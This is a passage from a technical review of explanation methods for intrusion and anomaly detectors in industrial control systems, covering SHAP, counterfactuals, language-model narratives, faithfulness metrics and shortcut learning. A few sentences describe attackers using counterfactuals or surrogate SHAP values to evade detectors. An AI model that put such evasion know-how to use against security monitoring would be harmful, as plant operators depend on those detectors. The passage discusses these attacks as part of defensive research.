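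The contributions do not show that either feature caused an attack, or that an attack occurred. A contractor who recalibrates the pump from a new laptop would produce the same score and the same contributions. If there was an intruder, the cause may have been a stolen password, which is not among the detector's inputs. The 0.50 is a share of the score, so it does not mean that write commands indicate an attack half the time.

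### What it means to leave a feature out

SHAP is popular partly because of its mathematical basis. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group. But the proof takes the function v as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v remains open and affects the result.

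The choice arises because most detectors need a complete input, so the calculation must fill in a value for any feature it leaves out. It can use a fixed value, such as zero or the mean, or draw values from a set of reference records. In the example above, "neither" meant ordinary commands from a familiar address. If the reference records instead come from a month of maintenance, half of them might involve a new address (B) and none might involve unusual write commands (A). The starting score is the average of 0.05 and 0.15, or 0.10. With A fixed, it is the average of 0.35 and 0.85, or 0.60. With B fixed it is 0.15, and with both it is still 0.85. The formula now gives A a contribution of 0.60 and B only 0.15.

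The importance of the new address has halved because new addresses were common in the reference month, even though the detector and the alert are the same. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the alert with different records. A vendor that displays SHAP values should therefore tell operators which records the alert is compared with, and update those records when the plant's normal operation changes.

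The formula also takes a lot of computation. Fifty sensors form about a quadrillion groups, so practical versions take shortcuts. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to get exact values quickly. KernelSHAP works with any model and fits a weighted linear model to a sample of groups, much as LIME does. According to the SCADA/ICS review, the fastest methods add roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds per alert on graphics processors. An analyst would not notice that delay, but it is too long for a shut-off that has to act within milliseconds. Averaging the size of the contributions over many alerts gives a global explanation, although a feature that matters greatly in a few rare attacks may then look unimportant.

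### LEMNA

Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA for security software, to address the two weaknesses they saw in LIME. Like LIME, it starts by altering copies of the input and recording the detector's output for each. It then fits a mixture of linear models, which can follow a curved boundary more closely than one straight line, and takes its explanation from the component that best fits the area around the alert.

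LEMNA handles linked features by adding a penalty, the fused lasso, that discourages very different weights for neighbouring features, so neighbours tend to enter or leave the explanation together. This suits the programs that Guo and colleagues studied, where the meaning of one byte depends on the bytes beside it. They tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files and on a tool that finds where functions begin in a program, and reported that its explanations matched the models more closely than those of earlier methods.

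The benefit may not carry over to a water plant. In a table of sensor readings, neighbouring columns could belong to unrelated pumps, while a valve and the flow meter it affects might be thirty columns apart. An engineer would first have to arrange the columns so that related sensors are close together, and a plant with branching pipes has no single right order.

### Gradients and reconstruction errors

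A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Neural networks already use gradients during training, so a program with access to the network can compute them for all inputs in a single backward pass, which takes much less computation than querying the detector thousands of times. The gradients are often shown as a heat map, with the inputs that have the largest gradients in the brightest colours.

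A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from importance. Many units inside a neural network level off once their input is large. If the unusual write commands have already pushed such a unit to its maximum, a few more or fewer change nothing, so their gradient is zero and the explanation omits them, although they are the main reason for the alert. Guo and colleagues describe this as the zero-gradient problem. Some later methods compare the input with a reference case, which someone has to choose, as with SHAP. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path between the reference and the input.

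Many anomaly detectors for industrial plants offer a simpler explanation. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If developers train it only on normal operation, it rebuilds abnormal readings poorly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. The operator can then look at the sensors with the largest errors, without extra computation. But the network uses all the readings to rebuild each one, so a single falsified level reading can also increase the error for a flow meter that is working correctly. The Industry 5.0 review describes work that applies SHAP to the errors to find which inputs led to each poor reconstruction.

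### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the verdict. To find one, a program searches for the most similar input that falls on the other side of the alert threshold.

If the threshold in the two-feature example is 0.5, there are two counterfactual explanations. The score would have been 0.35 with a familiar source address and 0.15 with ordinary write commands, so either change would have prevented the alert. Both features were necessary in this sense, even though SHAP gave A considerably more credit than B. An analyst who has to dismiss or escalate the alert may find the counterfactual more useful because it suggests a specific check. For example, the network team might confirm that the address belongs to a replacement laptop missing from the detector's list. If the address had been listed, the detector would not have raised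 the alert.

The search can return physically impossible changes, such as a full flow of water through a closed valve. Engineers who know the plant well enough can add constraints to rule these out. The smallest change is also not necessarily the safest action. For example, it may be true of the detector that the alert would have stopped if the tank level had read 10 centimetres higher, but an intruder who is falsifying the level might make exactly that change next.

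Attackers can use counterfactuals to evade detection, because a counterfactual shows what change would turn an "attack" classification into "normal". The Industry 5.0 review cites a study that used counterfactual explanations in four kinds of attack on detectors, including evasion and model theft.

### Narratives from language models

Language models can turn a table of scores into a paragraph that a tired analyst will read. The value of that paragraph as evidence depends heavily on what the model received as input.

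In one arrangement, another program computes the evidence and the language model only puts it into words. Given the SHAP values above, the model might write that the alert rests mainly on unusual write commands together with a source address not seen before, and suggest checking for scheduled maintenance. A reader can check each statement about the score against those values. In the other arrangement, the model receives the alert and writes its own explanation, perhaps that an intruder on a compromised laptop is trying to overflow the tank. That may be a good guess, but it does not come from the calculation that raised the alert, and it would sound just as convincing if the detector had reacted to a faulty clock.

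Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, chose the first arrangement for industrial control systems because they considered language models too prone to hallucination to work directly on raw sensor readings. Their system first divides normal operation into situations by which pumps are running and which valves are open. For each sensor in each situation, it computes 13 statistics, such as the average level and the slope, over windows of 30 readings and stores each statistic's normal range. A language model then describes each range in a sentence, for example that the tank level should rise steadily while the inlet valve is open.

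When new readings arrive, fixed calculations compare them with the stored ranges. In clear cases, the language model receives the verdict, the current pump and valve states, the expected behaviour and a summary of the deviation. It writes a short diagnosis naming the pump or valve whose expected effect differs most from the readings. The model cannot change the verdict.

In ambiguous cases, where the plant enters a combination of settings missing from the training data and no stored range clearly fits, the language model also classifies the readings as normal or abnormal. Its text then explains its own classification rather than a separate calculation, so an operator has no separate verdict to check the explanation against. Operators probably also most need a reliable explanation in these unfamiliar situations. Woo and colleagues illustrate the diagnoses with a single attack, which shows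 how the system works but not how often its text is right.

Readable text can still improve understanding. *eX-NIDS* (2025) describes an earlier study by Ziem and colleagues in which language models explained the decisions of a tree-based intrusion detector. People who read these explanations scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about the decisions than people who received rule-based explanations. However, *eX-NIDS* notes that Ziem and colleagues did not rigorously test whether the explanations were correct.

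### Time windows and linked sensors

In the two-feature example, each feature is either present or absent. Plant data are harder to explain because the readings follow one another in time and depend on one another physically.

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) uses data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant used as a research testbed. Its detector examines ten consecutive readings, taken one second apart, from 44 sensors and actuators. Pump and valve states take up several columns each, which makes 69 features per second and 690 per window. Ordinary SHAP would return 690 contributions for each alert. Many earlier systems add these up for each sensor afterwards, which shortens the list, but positive and negative contributions can cancel out, and the calculation has still treated every second separately.

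That calculation can also give the detector physically impossible inputs. SHAP leaves out a reading by replacing it with a value from the reference records. A tank that stood at 2 metres throughout the window may then appear to drop to 0.9 metres for one second and recover in the next. The detector's training data contained no such change, so its score for the altered window is weak evidence of how it evaluated the real one.

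Linked sensors cause the same problem at a single point in time. If the calculation replaces the flow reading but keeps the pump's status, it can produce data showing a running pump with no flow, which itself looks like an attack. When several sensors carry the same information, the detector may rely on any one of them, so after an intruder closes a valve, a faithful explanation may highlight only the pressure reading. The SCADA/ICS review warns that noise, lost packets and unsynchronized clocks can also make explanations less reliable, and recommends deliberately testing for this.

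ShaTS, the method that Franco de la Peña and colleagues propose, groups the features before it computes any Shapley values, so that the members of a group stay together or leave together. It offers three groupings:

- By time: all readings from one second form a group, which helps to find the moment that set off the alert.
- By device: all readings from one sensor or actuator over the window form a group, which helps to find the equipment to inspect.
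- By process: all devices in one stage of the plant, such as filtration, form a group, which helps to decide whom to call.

Grouping also reduces the computation. An exact calculation needs 512 combinations per moment when the data is grouped into ten moments, and 32 per stage when it is grouped by the plant's six stages. Grouping by the 44 devices would still require almost nine trillion combinations per device, so ShaTS samples a small number of them.

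This solves only part of the problem, because ShaTS still fills in missing groups from reference records without checking that they fit the remaining groups. If the groups are devices, each tank's level readings stay in their recorded order over the ten seconds, but the calculation can pair them with pump readings from another day. If the groups are moments, the readings within each second are consistent, but values may jump from one second to the next. Grouping by process preserves the relationships within each stage but can break those between stages, where a disturbance often spreads. The operator also has to choose a grouping before knowing the type of anomaly, or compute all three.

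### How the reviews sort these methods

The methods compare as follows on the usual technical distinctions.

| Method | Kind | Scope | Needs the model's internals? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or a small decision tree | Intrinsic | Local and global | Yes, they are the explanation | The conditions that the alert met |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Local | No | Weights for a few features |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | Local, or global if averaged | No, though some fast versions do | A contribution for every feature |
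| ShaTS | Post-hoc | Local | No | A contribution for every group |
| LEMNA | Post-hoc | Local | No | A few features, often in groups |
| Gradients | Post-hoc | Mostly local | Yes | The sensitivity to each input |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Local | Usually not | A changed input that raises no alert |
| Language-model narrative | Post-hoc | Usually local | Depends on the evidence behind it | Sentences |

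Published taxonomies agree on most of these entries and differ mainly in what else they consider. Nadeem and colleagues pay the most attention to who uses an explanation and why. They distinguish three groups (model users, model designers and adversaries) and four purposes (assisting users, checking the model, checking the explanations and attacking the system). In the work they reviewed, 58% of studies aimed to assist users and 22.3% to support designers. Six studies treated users and designers as one group, and another 17 did not specify a reader. However, their "model user" category covers everyone from malware analysts to smartphone owners, so it does not separate a security analyst from the operator in a plant's control room. Their list dates from 2022 and has no category for language-model narratives.

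The Industry 5.0 review sorts detectors by whether the explanation is built into the model, produced before training or produced after training. The before-training category includes selecting informative features and plotting the data. Guo and colleagues would not accept that as explanation, because feature selection applies to the whole training set and cannot account for a particular decision. Their argument is the stronger one for alerts, although fewer and clearer features do make any later explanation easier to read. Only 23 of the review's 135 studies dealt explicitly with industrial systems and used data from that field. Another 78 used established benchmark datasets, mostly of ordinary network traffic. The categories also don't consider who will read the explanation, and the review calls research on human factors underdeveloped.

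Both reviews count attackers among those who benefit from explanations. The Industry 5.0 review describes a study in which attackers computed SHAP values on a stand-in model and used them to decide which features to alter, which cut the detection rate from 99% to between 34% and 50%. Restricting access to the defender's explanations may make an attack harder, but it would not have prevented this one because the attackers did not need them.

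The SCADA/ICS review comes closest to the needs of a water plant, and it shows that no explanation method can cite something the detector doesn't measure. Of ten recent industrial detectors, only two used information from industrial protocols, such as the codes that distinguish a write command from a read. Explanations of alerts from the other eight could not have given "unusual write commands" as a reason. The review also reports that two of the ten used explainable methods, but it is inconsistent about which study is the second, so the figure is best taken only as a sign that such work is rare. The review is less complete as a taxonomy, and its proposed design relies on SHAP, which has difficulties with time windows and linked sensors.

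### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the literature they reviewed, with a median of eight participants. The percentage could refer to either the 75 studies in their taxonomy or the more than 300 papers they read, so there could be about ten user studies or about forty. They attribute the shortage partly to the cost of analysts' time. Many researchers instead present a few examples of their own, which makes it easy to pick cases where the explanation looks good.

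Other reviews report similar findings with less precise figures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2023) examined 36 papers and found that few tested how explainable their methods were or whether the explanations had any practical effect. It singles out two for their experiments with people. One used an intrinsically interpretable model to advise non-experts on intrusion alerts and reported that it could reduce missed threats by 25%. For industrial systems, the SCADA/ICS review reports that few studies put operators in the loop but gives no number.

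Explanations are also hard to check in tests without people, because industrial datasets record when an attack took place but rarely include the correct reasons for an alert. The SCADA/ICS review therefore advises researchers to measure how closely post-hoc explanations match the model, how stable they are and whether they help users, rather than assume they are right.

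## Benchmark comparisons of detection performance and explanation quality

Researchers often say that more complex detection models are more accurate but harder to interpret. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) repeats this claim and presents a detector that combines decision trees with LIME and reaches 85% accuracy on a public dataset. One system's accuracy cannot test the claim, which would require comparing an interpretable detector with an opaque one on the same data.

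The claim also treats three separate drawbacks as one. A developer who chooses a readable model may lose detection performance. Keeping an opaque model and explaining its alerts afterwards leaves detection unchanged but uses computing time. With either approach, an explanation short enough for an analyst to read may omit part of the reason for the alert.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that trigger an alert. F1 combines them and is high only if both are:

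F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The detector in the earlier base-rate example, with ten attacks among a million events, has 99.9% accuracy and 99% recall, but its precision is about 1%, so its F1 is about 2%. Many papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, such as attacks and harmless traffic. This detector's macro-F1 would be 51%, because its F1 on harmless traffic is almost 100%.

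### Readable detectors against opaque ones

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, trained six kinds of detector on 42,258 records of drone traffic and flight data, to choose one for an experiment on how people rely on its advice. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best, with an F1 of 85.66. A single decision tree, which is readable only if it is small, came second with 83.27, ahead of a random forest (82.78) and a neural network (78.48). The researchers removed timestamps and other columns that would have revealed the correct labels. However, they chose XGBoost using the same test records on which they report its score, which slightly favours it.

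Nadeem and colleagues trained a nine-node decision tree to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on malicious and on normal traffic, was 83.6%, only slightly below that of an opaque model made of many trees. Both models relied heavily on port numbers and connection start times, a flaw that was easy to see in the small tree.

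Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four kinds of model on 3.6 million records from a testbed of connected devices. When the models used only features of the traffic's behaviour, such as volume and timing, the opaque LightGBM (another model made of many trees) had a macro-F1 of 92.58, and a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, had 90.62. Scores varied by 7 to 8 points between the three runs, so the gap between the models could be due to chance. Recall for individual attacks is more informative, because an average can hide a larger loss on some of them.

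| Attack | LightGBM | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding a device with traffic) | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 92.8% | 28.8% |
| Injection of false device messages | 88.6% | 45.9% |
| ARP spoofing (rerouting local traffic through the attacker) | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| DNS beaconing (hidden contact with an outside server) | 0% | 0% |

The linear model missed most of the password guessing, but these attacks are so rare in the dataset that missing them hardly affects the average. An operator who chose the model for its readability would need another way to catch them. Opaque models are not always reliable either, since a neural network missed a third of the password guessing.

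Flaws in the data can also exaggerate how much detection performance is lost by choosing a readable model. Each kind of attack in this dataset occurs in its own period, so a model can score well by learning dates. When Roy and Minu added timestamps, LightGBM rose to 99.28 and the linear model stayed at 90.62, because a single weight cannot pick out several separate periods. The gap grew from 2 points to almost 9, but the extra points came from a pattern that will not exist in any real network.

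### How to measure an explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) proposed six criteria for evaluating explanations in security and tested six explanation methods on two detectors of Android malware, one detector of malicious PDF files and one detector of source code flaws.

- Descriptive accuracy, a measure of faithfulness: the detector's score should fall quickly when a program deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest.
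- Sparsity: most features should get a relevance close to zero, because an analyst can check only a few.
- Completeness: the method should produce a usable explanation for every input. SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless Android app.
- Stability: repeated runs should agree. The measure is the number of features that two runs share in their top k, divided by k.
- Efficiency: explanations should not hold up the expert's work. LEMNA needed about an hour for an app with 530,000 features.
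- Robustness: an attacker should not be able to change the explanation separately from the verdict.

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, lists the same six criteria for E-XAI, a later framework that evaluates explanations of intrusion detectors.

The deletion test is the most common way to measure faithfulness. Write f(x) for the detector's score on an alert x, and f(x without top k) for its score after the program replaces the k features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

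faithfulness = average over k = 1 to K of [ f(x) − f(x without top k) ].

Nguyen and colleagues use this form with K = 5 and draw the replacement values from the training data. Warnecke and colleagues instead track the remaining score, so lower values are better in their results.

In the earlier example, an alert with unusual write commands (A) from a new address (B) scored 0.85. If an explanation ranks A first, deleting A lowers the score by 0.70 and deleting both lowers it by 0.80, an average drop of 0.75. If it ranks B first, the drops are 0.50 and 0.80, an average of 0.65, so the first explanation scores higher on the test. This result depends on the values that replace the deleted features. If they come from the maintenance month, when half of all addresses were new, deleting B lowers the alert's score by 0.25 instead of 0.50.

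Stability has a second meaning, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sen, Glomb and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, include this in a test environment for smart grids:

sensitivity(x) = largest value of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ for any x′ within r of x.

Here Φ(x) is the list of contributions for x, the double bars measure the size of the difference, and r is 0.01 on normalised data. A low value matters in a plant because sensors are noisy, and an operator would reasonably distrust an explanation that pointed to a different valve every second. An explanation that passes all of these tests can still identify the wrong device.

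### Why rankings of explanation methods disagree

Studies that apply these measures do not agree on the best method. In Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests, integrated gradients did best, averaging 0.43 across the four systems, and SHAP did worst, averaging 0.82 (lower is better). *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared methods on 2,000 intrusion alerts and found SHAP more faithful than integrated gradients. DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference case back through a neural network, did better than both.

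*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranked the explanation methods differently again. It measured faithfulness as a correlation, replacing features with their mean values. For neural networks on four datasets, SHAP averaged 0.63, integrated gradients 0.57, DeepLIFT 0.51 and LIME 0.28. The researchers then tested protocol-aware versions of the methods, which for LIME meant changing how it samples and repairs altered copies of the input. DeepLIFT overtook integrated gradients, and LIME fell to −0.07, so the features it ranked highly were no more important to the model than the others.

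This does not prove that the repaired copies made LIME worse, because the test also uses unrealistic values. For example, network records identify the TCP protocol by the number 6 and UDP by 17, so their mean, 11.5, matches neither protocol. The models, datasets and versions of SHAP also differed between the studies. A vendor's claim to use the most faithful method therefore means little unless the vendor also names the detector, the data and the replacement values.

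Repeatability is easier to establish but is weaker evidence, because a method can give the same wrong explanation every time. In the 2026 comparison, SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave identical explanations on every run because their calculations contained no randomness. LIME did so in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### A language model on energy control traffic

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured both detection and explanation. They used two public datasets of traffic in Modbus, the protocol that many controllers use to exchange readings and commands. Their program reduced each message to a few fields, including its direction, its function code (which shows whether it reads or writes a value), its length and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o,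 a language model from 2024, then labelled the message normal or critical, guided by written instructions and a few examples. The supervised detectors used the same fields but learned from the full set of labelled training messages.

| Detector | CIC Modbus: macro-F1 | CIC Modbus: recall on critical messages | LeMay: macro-F1 | LeMay: recall on critical messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
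| LightGBM | 0.966 | 0.882 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 0.953 | 0.861 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The language model did best on the first dataset and worst on the second, where it made about 25 times as many errors as LightGBM. On both datasets, the linear model came within about a point of LightGBM, so using a readable detector again reduced performance only slightly.

The language model's lead on CIC Modbus may be unreliable. Kong and colleagues report using one test set for all the detectors, but the detectors' scores imply different shares of critical messages. Calculated from accuracy, recall and F1, the share is about 41% for the language model and 20% to 22% for the supervised detectors. On LeMay, the shares are all between 54% and 58%, so those results are easier to accept.

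To explain a verdict, a second request asks the same model to copy the fields that support it and to suggest one change that would reverse it. Every field it cited did appear in the message, but this shows only that the model copied correctly. Kong and colleagues therefore tested the explanations by changing the input:

- Sufficiency: they kept only the cited fields. The verdict stayed the same, with no loss of confidence, in 95.6% of cases.
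- Necessity: they removed the cited fields. The verdict changed in 73.2% of cases, including 95.3% of critical verdicts but only 44.2% of normal ones.
- Counterfactual: they made the suggested change. The verdict reversed in only 23.4% of cases.

The first two results are good evidence that the cited fields influence the model's critical verdicts. They are weaker than they look, because a message has only about six fields and removing any three might change the verdict. A comparison with randomly chosen fields would show whether the choice of fields matters, but Kong and colleagues do not report one. The counterfactuals are too unreliable to show to operators, since three in four of the suggested changes would not have changed the verdict.

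Speed and price would also limit such a detector. The model took a median of 0.91 seconds per message, and processing 1,000 messages cost $0.42 to $1.42. A link that carries a message every 50 milliseconds carries about 1.7 million a day, which would cost roughly $730 to $2,450 to process. The model is better suited to reviewing messages that a faster detector has already flagged.

Language models have done much worse on readings from the physical process. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026), from RWTH Aachen University, tested one on data from the SWaT water treatment testbed. According to Help Net Security's account of the paper, *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, running the model on the whole process used up the memory of a 96-gigabyte machine. On separate parts of the process, the model raised alerts almost constantly,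 with a partial exception where the readings varied little, and the researchers could not tell why it raised any of them.

### The computing time of explanations

The time needed to compute a post-hoc explanation depends heavily on the detector. Tolay trained several detectors on CICIoT2023, a large dataset of attacks on connected devices, and used TreeSHAP to explain 5,000 predictions. This took 700.8 seconds for a random forest (140 milliseconds per prediction) and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost (0.3 milliseconds per prediction). At these speeds, explaining the 134,000 alerts from the Illinois centre's busiest day would take more than five hours for the random forest and about 40 seconds for XGBoost.

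XGBoost also had the best overall detection results, but the random forest raised fewer false alarms and its explanations were more stable. When Tolay made slight changes to the inputs that left the verdict the same and the detector's confidence almost unchanged, XGBoost's most important features changed more often than the random forest's. Sen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two ways of explaining the same combination of models. One took longer but was less sensitive to noise on some datasets, including one from a power system, though the differences were small.

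*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* reports that, among methods that work with neural networks, DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, integrated gradients 54.6 and LIME about 1,700. SHAP took between 250 and 2,000 milliseconds. These delays matter mainly when a system explains every record or runs on a small device beside the controller.

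Developers can reduce computing time by explaining only some verdicts, such as alerts and uncertain cases. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, Tolay's selection rules cut that time by 28% to 32% while still explaining the verdicts on about 90% of the attacks the detector had missed. This could help analysts find missed attacks, but only if they have time to review uncertain "normal" verdicts.

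### Short explanations against complete ones

An explanation that lists everything the detector used can be too long to read. For one malicious Android app, Warnecke and colleagues counted the features with a relevance above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. LEMNA marked 2,048 features, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through a neural network, marked 14. Across the four systems, the methods that were most faithful by deletion score also gave the shortest explanations, so the long lists seem to have included many features that did not matter.

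The conflict is sharper for global explanations. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate an opaque detector. The tree that closely imitated one random forest had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a whole. Trustee therefore keeps only the branches that cover the most records. For another detector, cutting the tree to three branches lowered its fidelity, or how closely it matches the detector, from 0.99 to 0.94.

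The branches that Trustee removed matter little to a developer who wants to know what the detector mainly relies on, but they may matter more to an analyst, because a rare attack probably follows one of them.

### Why near-perfect scores say little about a plant

Researchers often present results on general network data as progress in protecting infrastructure. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for critical infrastructure in the United States and reports 11 errors in 4,500 classifications. The abstract attributes this result to a type of model that is not among the four it lists as trained. The data come from CICIDS2017, which contains five days of traffic from a testbed that imitates an office network and includes no tank levels, valve positions or controller commands. The task was to distinguish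 floods of traffic from normal use.

Leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training, can raise scores further. Tolay found that 54.8% of the valid records in CICIoT2023 were exact duplicates, so a random split would put many identical records in both the training and test data. Roy and Minu measured a related effect by letting records from the same recording session appear in both sets. LightGBM's recall on attacks rose by up to 14 points, but its macro-F1 did not rise because it also produced more false alarms. Reporting only recall would therefore have been misleading.

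Artificial traffic gives detectors easy clues. In Roy and Minu's dataset, one computer sent 99.5% of the attack records, excluding ARP spoofing. Three of the four models found 28% of the DNS beaconing when the features included addresses, and none found any without them. Roy and Minu also cite audits of CICIDS2017 that found systematic errors in how its makers built and labelled it.

The share of attacks in these datasets is unrealistic too. About 98% of the records in CICIoT2023 belong to attacks. The detector from the base-rate example would have a precision above 99.9% there, instead of about 1%.

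Even a detector trained on data from the right plant can fail after a harmless change in conditions. The RWTH Aachen researchers simulated the same industrial process over wired and wireless links. The average time between messages stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but its standard deviation rose from under 0.5 to almost 1.5 milliseconds on a disturbed wireless channel. Help Net Security reports that this increase is enough to trigger false alarms in detectors that rely on timing. A plant that installs new radios could therefore receive repeated false alerts, each with a faithful explanation that the timing was abnormal.

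### How Trustee exposed shortcuts in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to find out what highly rated detectors had learned. The tool is model-agnostic and works as follows:

1. Record the detector's verdict on every training record.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce these verdicts on a random sample of the records.
3. Find test records on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the pool with the detector's verdict.
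4. Repeat, typically 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Cut this tree down to its largest branches.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, typically ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

An expert then checks whether the tree's decision rules make sense. Jacobs and colleagues found evidence of shortcuts or similar weaknesses in all seven published systems they examined, though they describe the problem as only likely or potential in three. They could use only systems with public code and data, so the seven do not represent the whole field.

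One detector trained on CICIDS2017 had an F1 of 0.999. Its decision tree began with the "time to live" field, which limits how many network devices a packet may pass through. In the testbed, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so this field alone could nearly separate the two. Jacobs and colleagues then ran the detector on traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 was 0.28 and it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service records. The labels for this test came from another intrusion detector, which can also make mistakes, but probably too few to explain such a large drop.

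A random forest trained on the same dataset had perfect scores on Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. Using the tree, the researchers noticed that the recorded attackers had never closed their connections. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks in which the attackers closed their connections, and the forest detected none of them.

The tool can produce a tree that agrees with a network perfectly but describes only part of what the network could use. In another case, a neural network examined the first 784 bytes of each session to separate encrypted VPN connections from other traffic, and a tree with three tests on three of those bytes reproduced all its classifications. When Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes, the network's F1 stayed at 0.955 because it could use other accidental clues nearby. F1 fell to 0.398 only after they altered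 the first 128 bytes.

Developers can act on such findings. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes three rounds of collecting data, training detectors and inspecting them with Trustee. The first round revealed a shortcut based on "time to live", and the second revealed another based on a setting in the server's replies. After the third, the researchers saw no obvious shortcuts, though they could not rule out hidden ones. LIME and SHAP had also pointed to the first shortcut, but the researchers did not consider that evidence sufficient to confirm it.

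Operators benefit indirectly. A waterworks might receive a better detector because its vendor found and removed a shortcut, but the extracted tree would not help the analyst decide whether a stuck water level is an attack. Recognising a shortcut also requires knowing both network protocols and how the data was produced. Jacobs and colleagues did not test whether security staff could do this, and they name studies with operators and security experts as a next step.

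## Tests of explanations against known attacks on industrial plants

Deletion tests only compare an explanation with the model, so they cannot show whether the explanation identifies the cause of an alarm. To test that, researchers need attacks with a record of exactly which component the intruder manipulated.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports a large test of eight attribution methods with five detectors, using 156 manipulations from two water testbeds and a simulated chemical process. It serves as a baseline for later work. When the alarm went off, the top-ranked component was the manipulated one in at most 39% of detected cases. Newer methods have done better in their developers' own tests, but none of those tests includes the simple ranking that did best in the 2024 study.

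### Two water testbeds and a simulated chemical process

SWaT, the water treatment testbed in Singapore, has 51 sensors and actuators and records their values every second. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which the plant's staff carried out attacks. WADI is a connected testbed for water distribution, and its dataset has 123 variables and 15 attacks.

The number of attacks counted in the SWaT recording varies by study. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives 41, Franco de la Peña and colleagues count 36 with a physical effect, and Fung and colleagues use 32. This makes results hard to compare across papers, even when the papers use the same four days of data.

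Some attacks change several components at once. Fung and colleagues scored each change separately, which gave 43 manipulations in SWaT and 24 in WADI. They added 89 from a chemical plant simulator, where they changed one sensor or actuator at a time and let the rest of the process respond.

These tests cover only part of a diagnosis. An explanation based on physical readings can identify a falsified level sensor, but not the laptop that sent the false value. To find the laptop, an analyst would have to look in the network traffic.

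### How AvgRank works

Each attribution method gives every sensor and actuator a score, and sorting the scores produces a list of suspects. Fung and colleagues measure how far down this list the manipulated component appears:

AvgRank = average over all detected manipulations of [ position of the manipulated component ÷ number of components ].

Suppose a plant has 50 components, and the manipulated one ranks 1st, 5th and 30th in three attacks. Dividing each rank by 50 gives 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, so the AvgRank is 0.24. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5.

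The same AvgRank puts the right component further down the list in a larger plant. An AvgRank of 0.187 is about tenth place among SWaT's 51 components, but 23rd among 123. One very bad result can also outweigh several good ones in the average, so it helps to look at how often the right component came first or in the top ten.

### What the operator would see when the alarm goes off

All five detectors learn only from normal operation. The autoregressive model predicts each reading from its own recent values, and PASAD compares each signal with its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict all the readings together from the previous 50. They raise an alarm when the average squared prediction error passes a threshold.

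The simplest explanation method ranks each component by its error at that moment. Two earlier studies reported good results with lists of the largest errors, but one covered ten attacks and the other covered two. The ranking did much worse on the larger set.

| Detector | Manipulations detected, of 156 | Right component first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
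| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

The autoregressive model detected 128 manipulations, with an AvgRank of 0.383, while the GRU detected only 86, with an AvgRank of 0.141. Fung and colleagues think the statistical detectors do badly here because they examine each component separately. If an intruder falsifies a tank level and the pump responds, the pump's behaviour also looks abnormal, and these detectors cannot relate it to the level reading.

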